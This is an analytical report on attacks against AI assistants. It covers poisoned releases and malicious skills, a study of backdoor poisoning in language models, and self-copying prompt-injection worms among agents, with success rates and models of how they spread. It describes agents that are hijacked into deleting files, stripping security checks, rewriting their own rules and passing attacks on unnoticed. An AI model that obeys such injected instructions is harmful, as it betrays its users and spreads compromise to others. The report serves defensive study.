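OpenClaw's developers made much the same mistake in entirely different code. OpenClaw has a tool that lets the model change some of the agent's settings, and a guard meant to protect the sensitive ones. According to an April 2026 advisory in GitLab's *OpenClaw* (2026), the guard did not cover the sandbox rules, the choice of add-ons or the MCP connections, so a model under an attacker's influence could change them permanently. A second advisory, published in May in the open-source vulnerability database OSV (2026), rates another gap in the guard as high severity. The developers fixed the problem by blocking all changes except those on a short approved list.

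A list of forbidden settings fails whenever a developer adds a new setting and forgets to forbid it, whereas a list of permitted settings blocks new ones by default. Copilot and OpenClaw also show that a monoculture of design can exist without shared code. One exploit would not have worked on both, but an attacker who understood the Copilot flaw would have known where to look in OpenClaw.

Most of these cases concern coding tools and self-hosted agents, partly because outsiders can inspect that software but cannot read the code on ChatGPT's servers. Flaws in shared libraries can also affect users of hosted assistants. In March 2023, a bug in redis-py, an open-source library that ChatGPT used to fetch stored data, showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI found that the bug might also have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active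 during one nine-hour period. No attacker was involved, but the affected users had done nothing except use the service, and no setting would have protected them.

### Poisoned releases

In July 2025 Amazon sent customers an update of the Amazon Q extension that contained an attacker's code. The code was meant to start Amazon Q with a prompt telling it to erase the user's files and cloud resources. The attacker had obtained a GitHub token, a digital key to Amazon's code repository, with broader permissions than it should have had. The attacker used the token to add the malicious code to the repository, and Amazon's build process automatically included that code in version 1.84.0, as AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains.

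Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection* retells the attacker's account, in which the code was inserted on 13 July and Amazon released it on 17 July. According to an article archived as mbgsec's *Amazon AI coding agent hacked to inject data wiping commands* (2025), Amazon began investigating on 23 July, after outside researchers reported a problem, and published a clean version the next day. The same article reports nearly one million installations of the extension. That total covers all versions, and Amazon has not said how many installations received version 1.84.0.

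The destructive prompt did little harm because a syntax error stopped the added code from running, so no model received the prompt. AWS says the malicious code changed nothing in customers' systems. The attacker told 404 Media (*Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*) that the aim was to expose Amazon's "security theater" and that the access would have allowed much worse. These claims are self-serving, but the one about access is plausible. A competent attacker would have tested the code and would have had little reason to use the model at all, since an extension can run ordinary malicious code directly. Even valid code might have failed on many machines, because it needed the command-line version of Amazon Q to be installed and the model to comply with an obviously destructive request.

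A month later, attackers used other people's AI tools more successfully. Nx, a program that JavaScript developers use to build large projects, is downloaded several million times a week. On 26 August 2025 the attackers published malicious versions of Nx through npm. They had stolen the publishing credential through a flaw in the project's automated checks, which ran part of a contributor's text as a command. The malicious versions stayed available for about five hours.

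When a developer installed one of these versions, a script collected access tokens and keys and looked for the command-line tools of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. If it found one, it started the tool with permission prompts switched off and instructed it to list files likely to contain passwords or cryptocurrency wallets. The script uploaded what it found to a new public repository in the victim's GitHub account. GitGuardian, a company that searches for leaked credentials, found more than 2,300 distinct secrets in those repositories.

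The attackers already controlled the developer's account on the machine, so the harness treated their prompt as the user's own, and they did not need to fool a model with hidden text. The AI tools gave them an already installed program that could search from a loose description of what to look for. They could have written such a program themselves, and the script stole many of the credentials without any model. The larger risk is that when a developer allows an assistant to work without confirmation, anyone else who gets onto the machine can use it that way too.

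The attack on Cline, another coding assistant, began with a public bug report. Adnan Khan, a security researcher, described the weakness on 9 February 2026, and eight days later somebody used a stolen credential to publish a malicious release. Khan's and Cline's accounts give the following chain:

1. Cline's developers used a bot built on Claude to sort issues, the bug reports and requests that anyone with a free GitHub account can submit. The harness placed the title of each new issue in the bot's context.
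2. A title could contain instructions. The bot had permission to run commands, so a successful injection made it install software that the attacker had prepared.
3. That software ran on a temporary machine that held no publishing credentials. But it could write to a cache, a store of files that GitHub keeps so that later jobs run faster.
4. The job that built Cline's nightly test releases used the same cache. When it loaded the attacker's files, it ran them with access to its credentials.
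5. The credentials for test releases also worked for the main product, because the marketplaces did not separate the two.
6. On 17 February somebody published version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool with one added instruction, which installed OpenClaw on the developer's machine.

The release stayed up for about eight hours and had roughly 4,000 downloads. OpenClaw is legitimate software, and the release did not start it, so the practical damage was small. The attacker could have used the same credential to publish a program that stole passwords.

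The second link would have been the easiest to cut. A bot that sorts bug reports needs to read them and attach labels, but not to run commands. Removing that permission takes a change of about one line in its configuration, barely inconveniences the developers, and would have worked however persuasive the title was. Separating the caches or the credentials would also have helped, but with more work and inconvenience. Making the model resist the injection would have been the hardest option and the least certain to work.

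Cline's developers also had an easy chance to stop the attack near its end. Khan says he first reported the problem on 1 January and got no useful reply. After he published it, the developers removed the bot within an hour and began replacing the credentials, but they deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one working. Most of the attack chain was already broken when the malicious release went out, but an attacker who has a stolen credential no longer needs the flaw that provided it.

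In September 2025, the npm worm Shai-Hulud used each publishing credential it stole to infect more packages. When a developer installed an infected package, the worm searched their machine for more credentials with TruffleHog, a legitimate tool for finding leaked secrets. CISA reported more than 500 affected packages. One of them, a small library for handling colours, had about two million downloads a week. Analysts at Wiz thought the first credentials probably came from the Nx theft.

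The version that returned in November ran before installation finished, so a failed or cancelled installation could still infect the machine. It left stolen credentials in more than 25,000 public repositories, and if it could neither spread nor send anything out, it tried to delete the user's files. Shai-Hulud used no language model and did not target assistants in particular, but OpenClaw, Cline, several vendors' coding agents and many MCP servers reach their users through npm. Infecting one maintainer of a package they all include could have been enough to compromise them all.

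The largest comparable case in an AI package came in March 2026. LiteLLM is a library that lets programs use models from many different companies, and it had around three million downloads a day from PyPI, the main collection of Python packages. Its automated build used Trivy, a security scanner that a criminal group known as TeamPCP had poisoned a few days earlier to steal credentials. That gave the group LiteLLM's publishing credential. On 24 March, TeamPCP used the credential to publish two versions of LiteLLM that collected cloud keys, passwords and other secrets. In one of them, the malicious code ran every time Python started, even if the program being run never used LiteLLM.

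A mistake in the malicious code revealed the attack. The code started a new copy of Python, which ran the code again, and so on until the computer ran out of memory. A developer whose machine had crashed traced the cause to LiteLLM, which had been installed as a dependency of an MCP server in his code editor. PyPI blocked the package within hours. Developers were as lucky as they had been with XZ Utils, where a half-second delay exposed the backdoor. LiteLLM is an unusually good target because it connects to many AI vendors and has to hold an access key for each one.

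### Malicious connectors and skills

Users install connectors and skills by choice, so an attacker who publishes one doesn't need a software flaw or a stolen credential. In September 2025 the security company Koi reported on postmark-mcp, an MCP server that let assistants send email through a commercial service with which its author had no connection. The first fifteen versions worked as described, but the sixteenth added a line of code that sent a blind copy of every message to an address the author controlled. Koi counted about 1,500 downloads a week. The model worked correctly throughout, since it called the tool to send a message and the tool sent it.

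ClawHub, the marketplace for OpenClaw skills, attracted the same sort of attacker within weeks of OpenClaw's rise. At first, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish there. In early February 2026, Fortune (2026) cited a report from OpenSourceMalware, a project that tracks malicious packages. The report described 14 fake skills that posed as cryptocurrency trading tools and infected the computers of people who installed them. Koi and another security company, Snyk, followed with larger audits.

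| Audit | Skills examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Koi, 1 February 2026 | 2,857, the whole marketplace | 341 malicious (12%), of which 335 belonged to one campaign |
| Snyk, 5 February 2026 | 3,984, from ClawHub and a second site | 534 with a critical security problem (13%); 76 confirmed as malicious (2%) |
| Koi, mid-February 2026 | More than 10,700 | 824 malicious (about 8%) |

Koi's 12% and Snyk's 13% measure different things. Snyk's 534 skills include careless ones, such as those with a password left in the text, and it confirmed far fewer as malicious. Koi's figure comes mostly from one campaign that uploaded the same trick under hundreds of names. Without that campaign, Koi would have found six malicious skills, or 0.2%. A share of the catalogue therefore mainly reflects how many skills a few attackers uploaded, and is a poor guide to a user's chance of installing something harmful.

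Installations would be a better measure, but the marketplace's counts were unreliable. The security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly uploaded a harmless test skill and used a flaw in the counter to add more than 4,000 fake downloads, which made it the most popular skill on the site. The inflated count attracted real users, but far fewer than it displayed: 16 developers in seven countries ran the skill in the next eight hours.

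OpenClaw's maintainers responded in February by sending every skill to VirusTotal, a Google service that checks files with dozens of antivirus programs. They warned that this would not catch every malicious skill. Antivirus programs look mainly for code they have seen before or code that behaves suspiciously when it runs. Many of the skills in the large campaign that Koi found contained no malicious code. Their instructions listed an extra program as a requirement and said where to get it, so the scanner examined an ordinary text document while the malware was on another website.

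A skill can also do harm without any download. Suppose a skill tells the assistant to copy the user's notes to a certain web address every evening. The same instruction is a legitimate backup if the user owns the address and theft if the skill's author does, so a scanner would have to know who owns it and what the user wanted. A language model that reads the skill can judge this better than an antivirus program can, and VirusTotal has added one to do so. But the skill's author can check the scan result and reword the skill until it passes.

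Scanning at publication can also miss malicious changes that an author makes after attracting users with a harmless version, as postmark-mcp had already shown. Each new version therefore needs its own check, and users who update automatically receive the change before they have any reason to suspect it. Researchers have also tested whether skills can carry attacks that copy themselves.

### A poisoned model

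The model is itself a shared component, and vendors train it on text that strangers have published. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Alexandra Souly, Javier Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute examined how much of that text an attacker would have to write to plant a backdoor. A backdoor is a hidden response to a chosen phrase, called the trigger. Each poisoned document contained normal text, then the trigger, then random words. A model that learned the connection would produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared and behave normally otherwise.

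The researchers trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns), and gave larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text and repeated each training run with different random starting points. A hundred documents did not work reliably, but 250 were enough at every size. Those 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

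The largest model needed about the same number of poisoned documents as the smallest, although it was trained on more than twenty times as much text. Researchers had commonly assumed that an attacker needs to control a certain percentage of the training text, but training on more text apparently doesn't dilute the poisoned documents. Writing 250 web pages takes an afternoon. Getting them into the training data is harder, but possible. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in 2023 that an attacker could alter a small part of some large image collections for about $60 by buying expired web addresses that the collections still pointed to.

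This is strong evidence about how models learn, but it falls well short of demonstrating a compromised assistant. Making a model produce gibberish is a nuisance, but it doesn't let an attacker steal anything. A useful backdoor would have to make the model request a particular tool with particular contents, and the researchers left open whether such complicated behaviour needs more documents. They also did not establish that the same number would be enough for models much larger than 13 billion parameters.

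They also tested the main models straight after their basic training. Before release, a vendor filters the training text and then trains the model further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. In some additional experiments, more training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor. But Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2024 that safety training failed to remove backdoors they had deliberately built into models, and that the backdoors were more persistent in larger models. Hubinger's group controlled the training, which an outsider with 250 web pages does not, so neither result shows what would happen to a backdoor planted through the web in a commercial model.

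If a backdoor did survive, its trigger would probably work on nearly every copy of the model, unlike an ordinary injection. The attacker could hide the trigger in an email or web page. But the harness would still control which tool requests run, and the vendor could filter out the trigger once someone identified it. Nobody has publicly documented such a backdoor in a widely used assistant. This is weak evidence that none exists, because a backdoor that responds only to a secret phrase would not show up in ordinary use or in most tests.

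## Instructions that copy themselves between assistants

In EchoLeak, the attacker had to send an email to every victim. But a hidden instruction can also tell the assistant that reads it to pass it on. Such a text, a self-copying prompt, spreads when three conditions hold:

1. An assistant that reads the text obeys it.
2. The assistant reproduces the text, or a version that still works, in something it writes, such as an email, a file or a chat message.
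3. Another assistant reads that output.

The second assistant is then in the same position as the first. If any condition fails, the chain stops. For example, it stops if an assistant prints a perfect copy in an answer that only its user sees, or sends the copy to somebody who has no assistant. A carrier is any document, message, file or memory entry that holds the text until an assistant reads it.

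A software worm spreads by running code. Slammer's code, for example, ran wherever the vulnerable program was listening. A self-copying prompt does nothing until a model reads it. The same copy may work on one reading and fail on the next, and the model may reword it while copying. But text doesn't depend on an operating system or a memory layout, so the prompt can pass between assistants that have no code in common. Although the prompt spreads as text, an assistant that obeys it may well run code for the attacker if it has a tool for that.

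A chain letter also contains instructions to copy it, but it spreads only if people are persuaded to send it on. A self-copying prompt can spread without users believing it or even seeing it, though they may unknowingly help, for instance by attaching an affected file to their next request.

### The first demonstration, in mail assistants

In March 2024, Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi published *Here Comes the AI Worm*, which described a self-copying prompt they called Morris II, after the worm of 1988. They tested it on an email system that they had built in a laboratory, as Dark Reading's *Zero-Click GenAI Worm Spreads Malware, Poisoning Models* reports. Like Copilot, its assistant searched stored mail for relevant messages and added them to the context. Schneier, in *LLM Prompt Injection Worm*, reproduces Nassi's explanation of how the attack moved:

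1. The attacker sends an email containing the prompt, and the victim's mail system stores it.
2. The user later asks the assistant something, and the search retrieves the attacker's email.
3. The model, GPT-4 or Gemini Pro, follows the prompt and writes an answer that contains private details from other emails.
4. The assistant uses that answer in a reply to somebody else. The recipient's system stores the reply, which now carries the prompt, and the same thing can happen there.

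In a second version, the researchers hid the prompt in an image, which made the assistant forward the message to other people.

Zhang and colleagues, who were distinguishing their own worm from Morris II, call the Morris II setting a toy sandbox with simplified assistants. That description of the software is fair, but the weak point Morris II targeted was realistic, because EchoLeak exploited the same retrieval step in Microsoft 365 Copilot a year later. A more important limit is that Morris II stayed in the mailbox. Its prompt acted only when a search happened to retrieve the infected message, and it changed nothing in the assistant itself.

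### A worm among OpenClaw agents

AgentWorm, an attack that Zhang and colleagues first published as ClawWorm, stores the copying instruction more permanently. It gets an OpenClaw agent to write the attacker's text into the file of operating rules that the harness loads at the start of every session. The text adds two instructions to the file. The first is to carry out the attacker's task whenever a session starts, and the second is to pass the attack on whenever the agent is active in a group chat.

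An infected agent can reach the next one by three routes:

- **Web page.** It posts a link in the chat, and the other agent fetches the page and copies the instructions into its own rules.
- **Skill.** It recommends a malicious skill from ClawHub, whose set-up instructions make the other agent change its rules.
- **Direct message.** It sends the full text, asks the other agent to adopt it, and then compares what that agent saved with the original.

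The researchers ran several copies of unmodified OpenClaw on one computer. The copies had separate settings and could communicate only through a relay that imitated a chat service. The researchers infected the first agent by hand, and any further spread depended on the agents. They combined each of the three routes with each of three malicious tasks: collecting information about the computer, wasting its computing power, and fetching further orders from a web address. They tried each combination 50 times on each of five models, for a total of 2,250 trials. In each trial, the infected agent could make up to three attempts, each lasting up to eight conversational turns.

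A trial counted as a success only if the target agent saved the text in its rules, carried out the task after a restart, and included the attack in its reply to a routine message. By that measure, 63% of trials succeeded.

| Model | Web page | Skill | Direct message | All routes | All routes, first attempt only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 66% | 91% | 96% | 84% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73% | 89% | 71% | 78% | 54% |
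| GLM-5 | 39% | 90% | 39% | 56% | 48% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 42% | 87% | 39% | 56% | 46% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 37% | 53% | 31% | 40% | 22% |
| All five | 51% | 82% | 55% | 63% | |

Skills were the most successful route overall, and the only one that worked nearly as well on GLM-5 and Nemotron as on the most compliant models. An agent that resists a stranger's request in a chat may accept the same request from a skill, presumably because installing one normally involves following set-up instructions. The 82% is probably somewhat high, because the researchers had the skill packages in place before the trials began, whereas a real attacker would have to get one onto ClawHub and keep it there.

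In trials by Zhang and colleagues, the worm succeeded 69% of the time when its task was collecting information and 57% when it was fetching remote orders. With 750 trials of each, chance is a very unlikely explanation for the difference, so the figures don't support their conclusion that the malicious task made no difference to the worm's success. On GLM-5, direct messages succeeded in 62% of trials with the first task and 16% with the second. An attacker who wants full control of the victims may therefore have to accept slower spread than one who only wants to collect information.

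Repeated attempts nearly doubled the success rate on Kimi, from 22% to 40%, but raised it on GLM-5 only from 48% to 56%. If attempts on GLM-5 had been independent, three of them would have got the text saved at least 86% of the time (1 − 0.52³ ≈ 0.86), but GLM-5 saved it in only 64% of trials. As with the repeated injections against Claude, some combinations evidently worked at once and others hardly worked at all, so repeating the attack helped less than the average success rate suggests.

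### Agents that spread the attack without carrying it out

Because the worm makes separate entries for the attacker's task and for copying, an agent can follow one and ignore the other. Kimi saved the text in 65% of trials and passed it on in 55%, but carried out the task in only 48%, so in at least 7% of trials it spread the attack without doing the attacker's task. It often refused a suspicious command after the restart but still obeyed the rule about group chats. The other four models also passed the attack on more often than they carried out the task, by 2 to 6 percentage points.

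Zhang and colleagues compare these agents to people who carry a disease without symptoms. Owners have often discovered attacks through their side effects, as with the Morris worm and the poisoned LiteLLM release, but an agent that only adds a few lines to its chat messages gives its owner much less reason to investigate. Anyone who counted infections by the damage they caused would also undercount them.

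Infected agents never recovered by themselves. In a further 90 trials, the researchers restarted each infected agent five times, and the text was still in the rules file after every restart. The agents carried out the task after 78% to 90% of restarts, depending on how they had been infected.

### What a copy loses on the way

The 63% figure covers only the first two conditions for a self-copying prompt. A trial ended when the agent put the attack into a message, whether or not another agent then obeyed it. Zhang and colleagues tested the complete cycle separately, in 90 chains of up to five hops, where a hop is one agent infecting the next.

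| Route | Average length of chain (maximum 5) | Success rate per hop |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | 4.8 | 96% |
| Web page | 4.1 | 86% |
| Direct message | 3.0 | 74% |

Direct messages did worst because the model had to write out the attack again at every hop. As it was rewritten, an order from a coordinator could become a suggestion from a colleague, and the instructions about which settings to change became vaguer. The other two routes avoid this problem because each agent passes on only a link or the name of a skill, which the next agent uses to get the original text.

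Small differences per hop compound over a long chain. If these rates held beyond the fifth hop, a single line of infection through skills would survive ten hops about 66% of the time (0.96¹⁰), compared with 5% for direct messages (0.74¹⁰). Real outbreaks branch, so one broken line may not end them, but each break prevents all the infections that would have followed from it.

The reliable routes each depend on a single web page or skill staying online. Removing it stops all further copying by that route, much as defenders stopped WannaCry from spreading by taking over its web address. An attacker therefore has to choose between these routes and the direct message, which carries everything it needs but degrades as it is copied.

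The chain results probably overstate how easily the worm spreads. The researchers used MiniMax-M2.5 unless they stated otherwise, so these agents apparently all ran the model that had complied most often. In a mixed population, the worm would also have to pass through agents running models like Kimi, which complied less often.

Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, tried to make the text itself more durable. They used one model to write attacks, a second to summarise, paraphrase and shorten them as a busy agent might, and a third to judge whether the result would still be saved, passed on and obeyed. The best versions kept more of their effect than ordinary ones. Zha and Wang don't report how much more, so it is hard to say whether this approach would make direct messages as durable as skills. It does suggest that an attacker could reduce the decay with some automated trial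 and error.

### Write, read, act

Zha and Wang also explain why an attack can survive the end of a conversation. They describe three events that must happen in a particular order:

1. **Tainted write.** The agent saves the attacker's text, or its own paraphrase of it, in a file or memory entry.
2. **Exposed read.** Later, perhaps in another session, the harness places the contents of that file in the model's context.
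3. **Risky action.** Under the influence of what it has just read, the model requests something that can do harm or spread the attack, such as changing settings, running a command or messaging another agent.

In their notation this is W(f) ≺ R(f) ≺ A, where f is the file and ≺ means "happens before". Each of the three steps is normal by itself, since agents save notes, reread them and send messages all day. The danger comes from the sequence, and hours or days may separate the steps, so a filter that checks one exchange at a time can easily miss it.

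An exposed read puts the file's text into the model's context. If an ordinary program checks the file and returns only "valid" or "not valid", the attacker's words never reach the model and the attack can't continue. Zha and Wang conclude that reading is more dangerous than writing for agents of this kind. This helpfully corrects the usual view that an attacker must change something to do damage, but the ranking goes too far, because their own sequence can't begin without the write.

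The researchers' attack used files of pending tasks. Many agents run at set intervals, check such a file and do whatever it lists. If an attacker's text gets into the file, the model reads it at the next scheduled check, without any user input. The agent then posts a message in a shared chat, another agent reads the message and saves it to its own task file, and the cycle repeats.

Zha and Wang tested three open-source harnesses connected to chat services such as Slack and Telegram through the researchers' own accounts. An automatic search of the source code found 31 places where the agent could save text that would later return to its context. In each harness, one message from an account without special rights infected a chain of three agents. They also report a chain of three in which the same attack crossed from one harness to another through a shared chat. In further tests, an agent with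 few permissions passed the attack to one that could run commands, and an infected agent sent out its own instructions and the files in its workspace.

These results would be more persuasive if Zha and Wang reported more numbers. They give a success rate of 100% for both models they tested, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but not the number of trials, so 100% could mean three out of three. They say that agents obeyed more often when the saved text came back as part of the user's request than as part of the standing instructions, but they describe the two rates only as "high" and "lower". They report no measured spreading times. They withhold the names of the harnesses, the vulnerable files and the wording of the attacks because the developers were still working on repairs, but that is hardly a reason to leave out the number of trials.

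AgentWorm succeeded in most trials even though its text returned as part of the model's standing instructions, the position that Zha and Wang found less effective.

AgentWorm also worked on another harness, Hermes Agent, though less easily. Hermes has its own code, but it uses similar rule files and can install skills from ClawHub. Its scanner blocked the original attack every time, so Zhang and colleagues rewrote the attack. In 60 trials with MiniMax-M2.5, the new version succeeded 57% of the time, compared with 91% for the skill route on OpenClaw with the same model. Part of the difference arose because Hermes at first loads only a short description of each skill, and gives the model the full instructions only if something in the conversation calls for that skill.

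So an attacker can reuse the idea behind the worm, and sometimes its exact text, on other harnesses. This is another monoculture of design, like the settings flaws in GitHub Copilot and OpenClaw.

### A finished document as the next carrier

AgentWorm needs agents that share a chat. Måløy found a way for a prompt to copy itself in Microsoft 365 Copilot through one of the most ordinary activities in an office, writing a report from earlier reports. He gives the following example:

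1. An employee downloads a market analysis from a trusted website that an attacker has broken into. The document contains hidden instructions.
2. The employee gives it to Copilot in Word as source material for a financial report.
3. Copilot follows the instructions as though they belonged to the request. It alters figures in the new report and copies the hidden text into it.
4. The employee saves the report and shares it with colleagues. It looks like normal internal work.
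5. A colleague uses it as a source for another document, and Copilot repeats the process.

From the fourth step on, the attack no longer needs the attacker's original file. The company could delete that file and block the website, and the copies would still work. Each copy also comes from a colleague, so it seems more trustworthy than the original.

The hidden text is white and very small, so a reader sees a blank space. According to The Next Web's *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers*, Word removes colour and font size before it passes a document to the model, so the model gets the hidden words in the same form as everything else on the page. TechRadar's *Expert warns this dangerous Microsoft Word worm can burrow into Copilot* adds that the attack needs no macros (small programs stored inside a document), malware or code execution. Antivirus software that looks for these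 would therefore find nothing.

ILOVEYOU also reached people through colleagues, but the user had to open an attachment that had no proper business purpose. In the Copilot attack, each user is doing what Microsoft sells the product for, which makes the mistake much harder to avoid. This reliance on ordinary use also limits how fast the attack spreads. The Next Web points out that it doesn't spread on its own, because somebody has to use an affected document in another Copilot drafting or editing task for each hop. Many reports are never reused this way, but a template or a quarterly forecast may be used in dozens of later documents.

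Måløy reproduced the copying on 15 July 2026 with GPT-5.6, the newest model available to him, after Microsoft had tried twice to fix the problem. His result is consistent with that model's good scores against GPT-Red, because a model can resist nearly all of a large set of attacks and still follow one that a patient researcher has fitted to a particular product. For a worm, a single working attack matters more than the model's resistance to the others, because every copy repeats it.

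One researcher's proof of concept can't show how often the copying would succeed across the varied documents of a large company, or how many people would notice the altered figures, which are far more conspicuous than the hidden text. An attack that copied only the instructions and left the figures alone might spread further.

### Attacks that a model found by itself

OpenAI, like Zha and Wang, had models write the attacks. *Self-replicating prompt injections exist*, which OpenAI posted on 25 September 2026, describes text that its attacking models found during the training of GPT-5.6. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) dates the discovery to 27 June.

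The method extended the one Wallace and colleagues had used for GPT-Red. An attacking model still had to make an agent do something its user hadn't asked for, but according to CBINEWS's Chinese trade press report *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), it now earned its reward only if the agent also repeated the attack where others could read it. The agents worked on ordinary practice tasks, many involving mail and calendars.

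The published examples cover several kinds of carrier:

- **Mail.** A user asked an agent to answer a message from a personal trainer's assistant and arrange a session. The message contained instructions to reply in Spanish and quote the whole original. The agent did both, so its reply contained the instructions too.
- **Files.** A user asked for a spreadsheet made from a set of data. A false system warning in the data led the agent to delete a folder of reports and copy the attack into a file.
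- **Code.** A false note, which looked like the harness's summary of earlier work, made an agent remove a security check from the script that builds a program. Here the attack copied itself into comments in the code.
- **Slack.** The first message gave no harmful order and only pointed the agent to other messages. These drew it away from the user's task step by step, until it sent messages to people the attacker had chosen and reposted the attack.

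Antipov (2026), in *Prompt injection научилась размножаться через письма, файлы и комментарии к коду*, explains that the Slack method avoids directly demanding anything forbidden. Each message gives the agent a plausible reason to read the next, and no single message contains the whole attack. A filter that inspects messages one by one would presumably have more difficulty recognising it.

In the mail and file cases, the attacker and the victim were both research models based on GPT-5.4-mini. In the Slack case, the victim was GPT-5.5, and another copy of GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, found the attack. All the tools were simulated, so no agent sent a real email or deleted real reports.

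The models looked for self-copying text because OpenAI rewarded them for it, so the finding shows that an automated attacker can discover such text when it tries, including against a strong model. Zha and Wang had already automated the writing of self-copying attacks, but they reported results only for two weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The term "self-replicating" slightly overstates what the examples show. Cross notes that they show one agent reproducing the attack, not a chain of agents. In the mail example, the agent's reply also goes back to the sender, who already has the text. To reach a new victim, the attack would need other people on the same thread, or a user who later forwards it. Morris II avoided this problem by remaining in the mailbox until the assistant wrote to somebody else.

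### How realistic the five settings are

| Experiment | Product or testbed | Models | What people had to do at each hop | Did a second assistant pass it on? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris II, 2024 | Mail system built by the researchers | GPT-4, Gemini Pro | Use the mail assistant | Yes |
| AgentWorm, 2026 | Unmodified OpenClaw with an imitation chat service | MiniMax-M2.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-5, Nemotron-3-Super, Kimi-K2.5 | Nothing beyond ordinary chat | Yes, over up to five hops |
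| Zha and Wang, 2026 | Three unnamed open-source harnesses with test accounts | GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Nothing | Yes, over three hops |
| Copilot for Word, 2026 | The commercial product | GPT-5.6 in the July test | Use an affected document as a source and share the result | Yes |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Simulated tools in a training environment | GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.5 | Give the agent a task | Not shown |

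In no experiment did instructions spread through a widely used commercial product without human help. Måløy's experiment used the most realistic software, but its instructions spread by the slowest mechanism. The two experiments that ran without human help used agents whose owners had placed them in shared chats and allowed them to change their own rules or task files. Some OpenClaw owners run agents this way, but most users of ChatGPT or Copilot have nothing comparable.

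Even for OpenClaw, the measured rates are probably too high. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that other messages in a real chat would compete for the model's attention, and that a person might step in after seeing one agent ask another to change its configuration. Some chat services would also shorten or block the text. The researchers identified infections by looking for characteristic words in the saved rules, so a damaged copy that kept those words could still count.

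None of AgentWorm's five models comes from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Four of them were among the ten that OpenClaw users chose most often in March 2026 through OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models, so they represent some of the OpenClaw assistants in use. That ranking leaves out owners who buy access directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

One informal test suggests that attacks succeed much less often against a stronger model. Willison (2026) describes a public challenge in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email his OpenClaw agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and extract a secret from it. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and none got the secret. But Irarrázaval had told the agent not to reveal secrets, change its own files or run commands because of an email, and many owners never add such rules. The contestants were also trying to extract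 a secret, whereas a worm only has to get the agent to copy a message, which may look far more innocent. Still, applying AgentWorm's 63% to agents in general would be a mistake.

The results from OpenAI and Måløy show that a stronger model does not rule out copying. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 both reproduced an attacker's text, at least under the conditions of those tests. Quoting a message, reusing a paragraph and keeping a note about sources are normal parts of office work, so a request for any of them gives little sign of an attack.

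The Word attack spreads only when somebody asks Copilot in Word for a draft, and this human step may also become less common. If always-on agents such as OpenAI's dots wrote and sent routine documents by themselves, a copied instruction could spread without a colleague opening the file.

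## How fast such an attack could spread

How fast a self-copying instruction spreads depends on how many new victims each victim produces and on how long each step takes.

### When an outbreak grows and when it dies out

Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, described the spread of Code Red with an equation that epidemiologists had long used. Let *a* be the share of vulnerable machines that the worm has already infected, and *K* the number of new machines that one infected machine infects per hour at the start. Then

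d*a*/d*t* = *K* · *a* · (1 − *a*)

The number of new infections per hour is proportional to *a*, because every infected machine attacks others, and to 1 − *a*, because attacking a machine that is already infected gains nothing. The solution is *a* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*K*(*t* − *T*))), where *T* is the moment at which half the machines are infected. This is logistic growth, which is exponential at first and then slows as the worm runs out of new machines to infect.

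Staniford and his co-authors found that a *K* of about 1.8 fitted the Code Red outbreak of 19 July 2001, which implies that the number of infected machines doubled every 23 minutes. The later paper on Slammer gave 37 minutes for Code Red, so such estimates are rough. When the worm resumed on 1 August, *K* was about 0.7. The worm's code was the same, so Staniford's team inferred that owners had fixed slightly more than half of the vulnerable machines in between.

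The early stage of an outbreak takes most of the time. With a *K* of 1.8 and 359,000 vulnerable machines, a worm that starts on one machine needs about five hours to infect the first 10,000, then little more than three hours to reach 90% of the total. Staniford and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could skip the slow stage by collecting a list of 10,000 to 50,000 likely targets before releasing the worm. In an attack on mail assistants, an ordinary list of email addresses would serve this purpose.

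The equation assumes that an infected machine stays infected. If owners clean their machines, each one can infect others only for a limited time, and the reproduction number, R0, is the average number it infects in that time. With an R0 of 2, one victim leads to two, then four, then eight, and the twentieth generation has more than a million. With an R0 of 0.5, a thousand victims lead to 500, then 250, until the outbreak ends. When R0 is below 1, each original victim leads to an average of 1 / (1 − R0) victims in total, including itself, which is two when R0 is 0.5.

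Immunity, like clean-up, reduces the number of others each victim infects. If a share *p* of the population can't catch the infection, that number falls from R0 to R0 × (1 − *p*), so an outbreak dies out once *p* exceeds 1 − 1/R0.

### A mail assistant with invented numbers

For a self-copying prompt in email, R0 is roughly the product of four numbers: how many messages containing the prompt an infected assistant sends each day, the share of recipients whose assistant can both read and send mail, the chance that such an assistant follows the prompt and copies it, and the number of days before someone removes the prompt. All the inputs below are invented.

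| Case | Messages a day | Assistant reads and sends | Obeys and copies | Days before clean-up | R0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: few such assistants, a resistant model | 20 | 10% | 2% | 5 | 0.2 |
| B: many such assistants, a weaker model | 20 | 50% | 10% | 5 | 5 |
| C: as B, with fast clean-up | 20 | 50% | 10% | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Two of the inputs are five times larger in case B than in case A, so the result is 25 times larger. Both increases could happen without a new kind of attack, if more people connected their mail and an attacker found better wording. Immunity alone would stop the outbreak in case B only if 80% of the assistants were immune. Cleaning up in half a day would also stop it.

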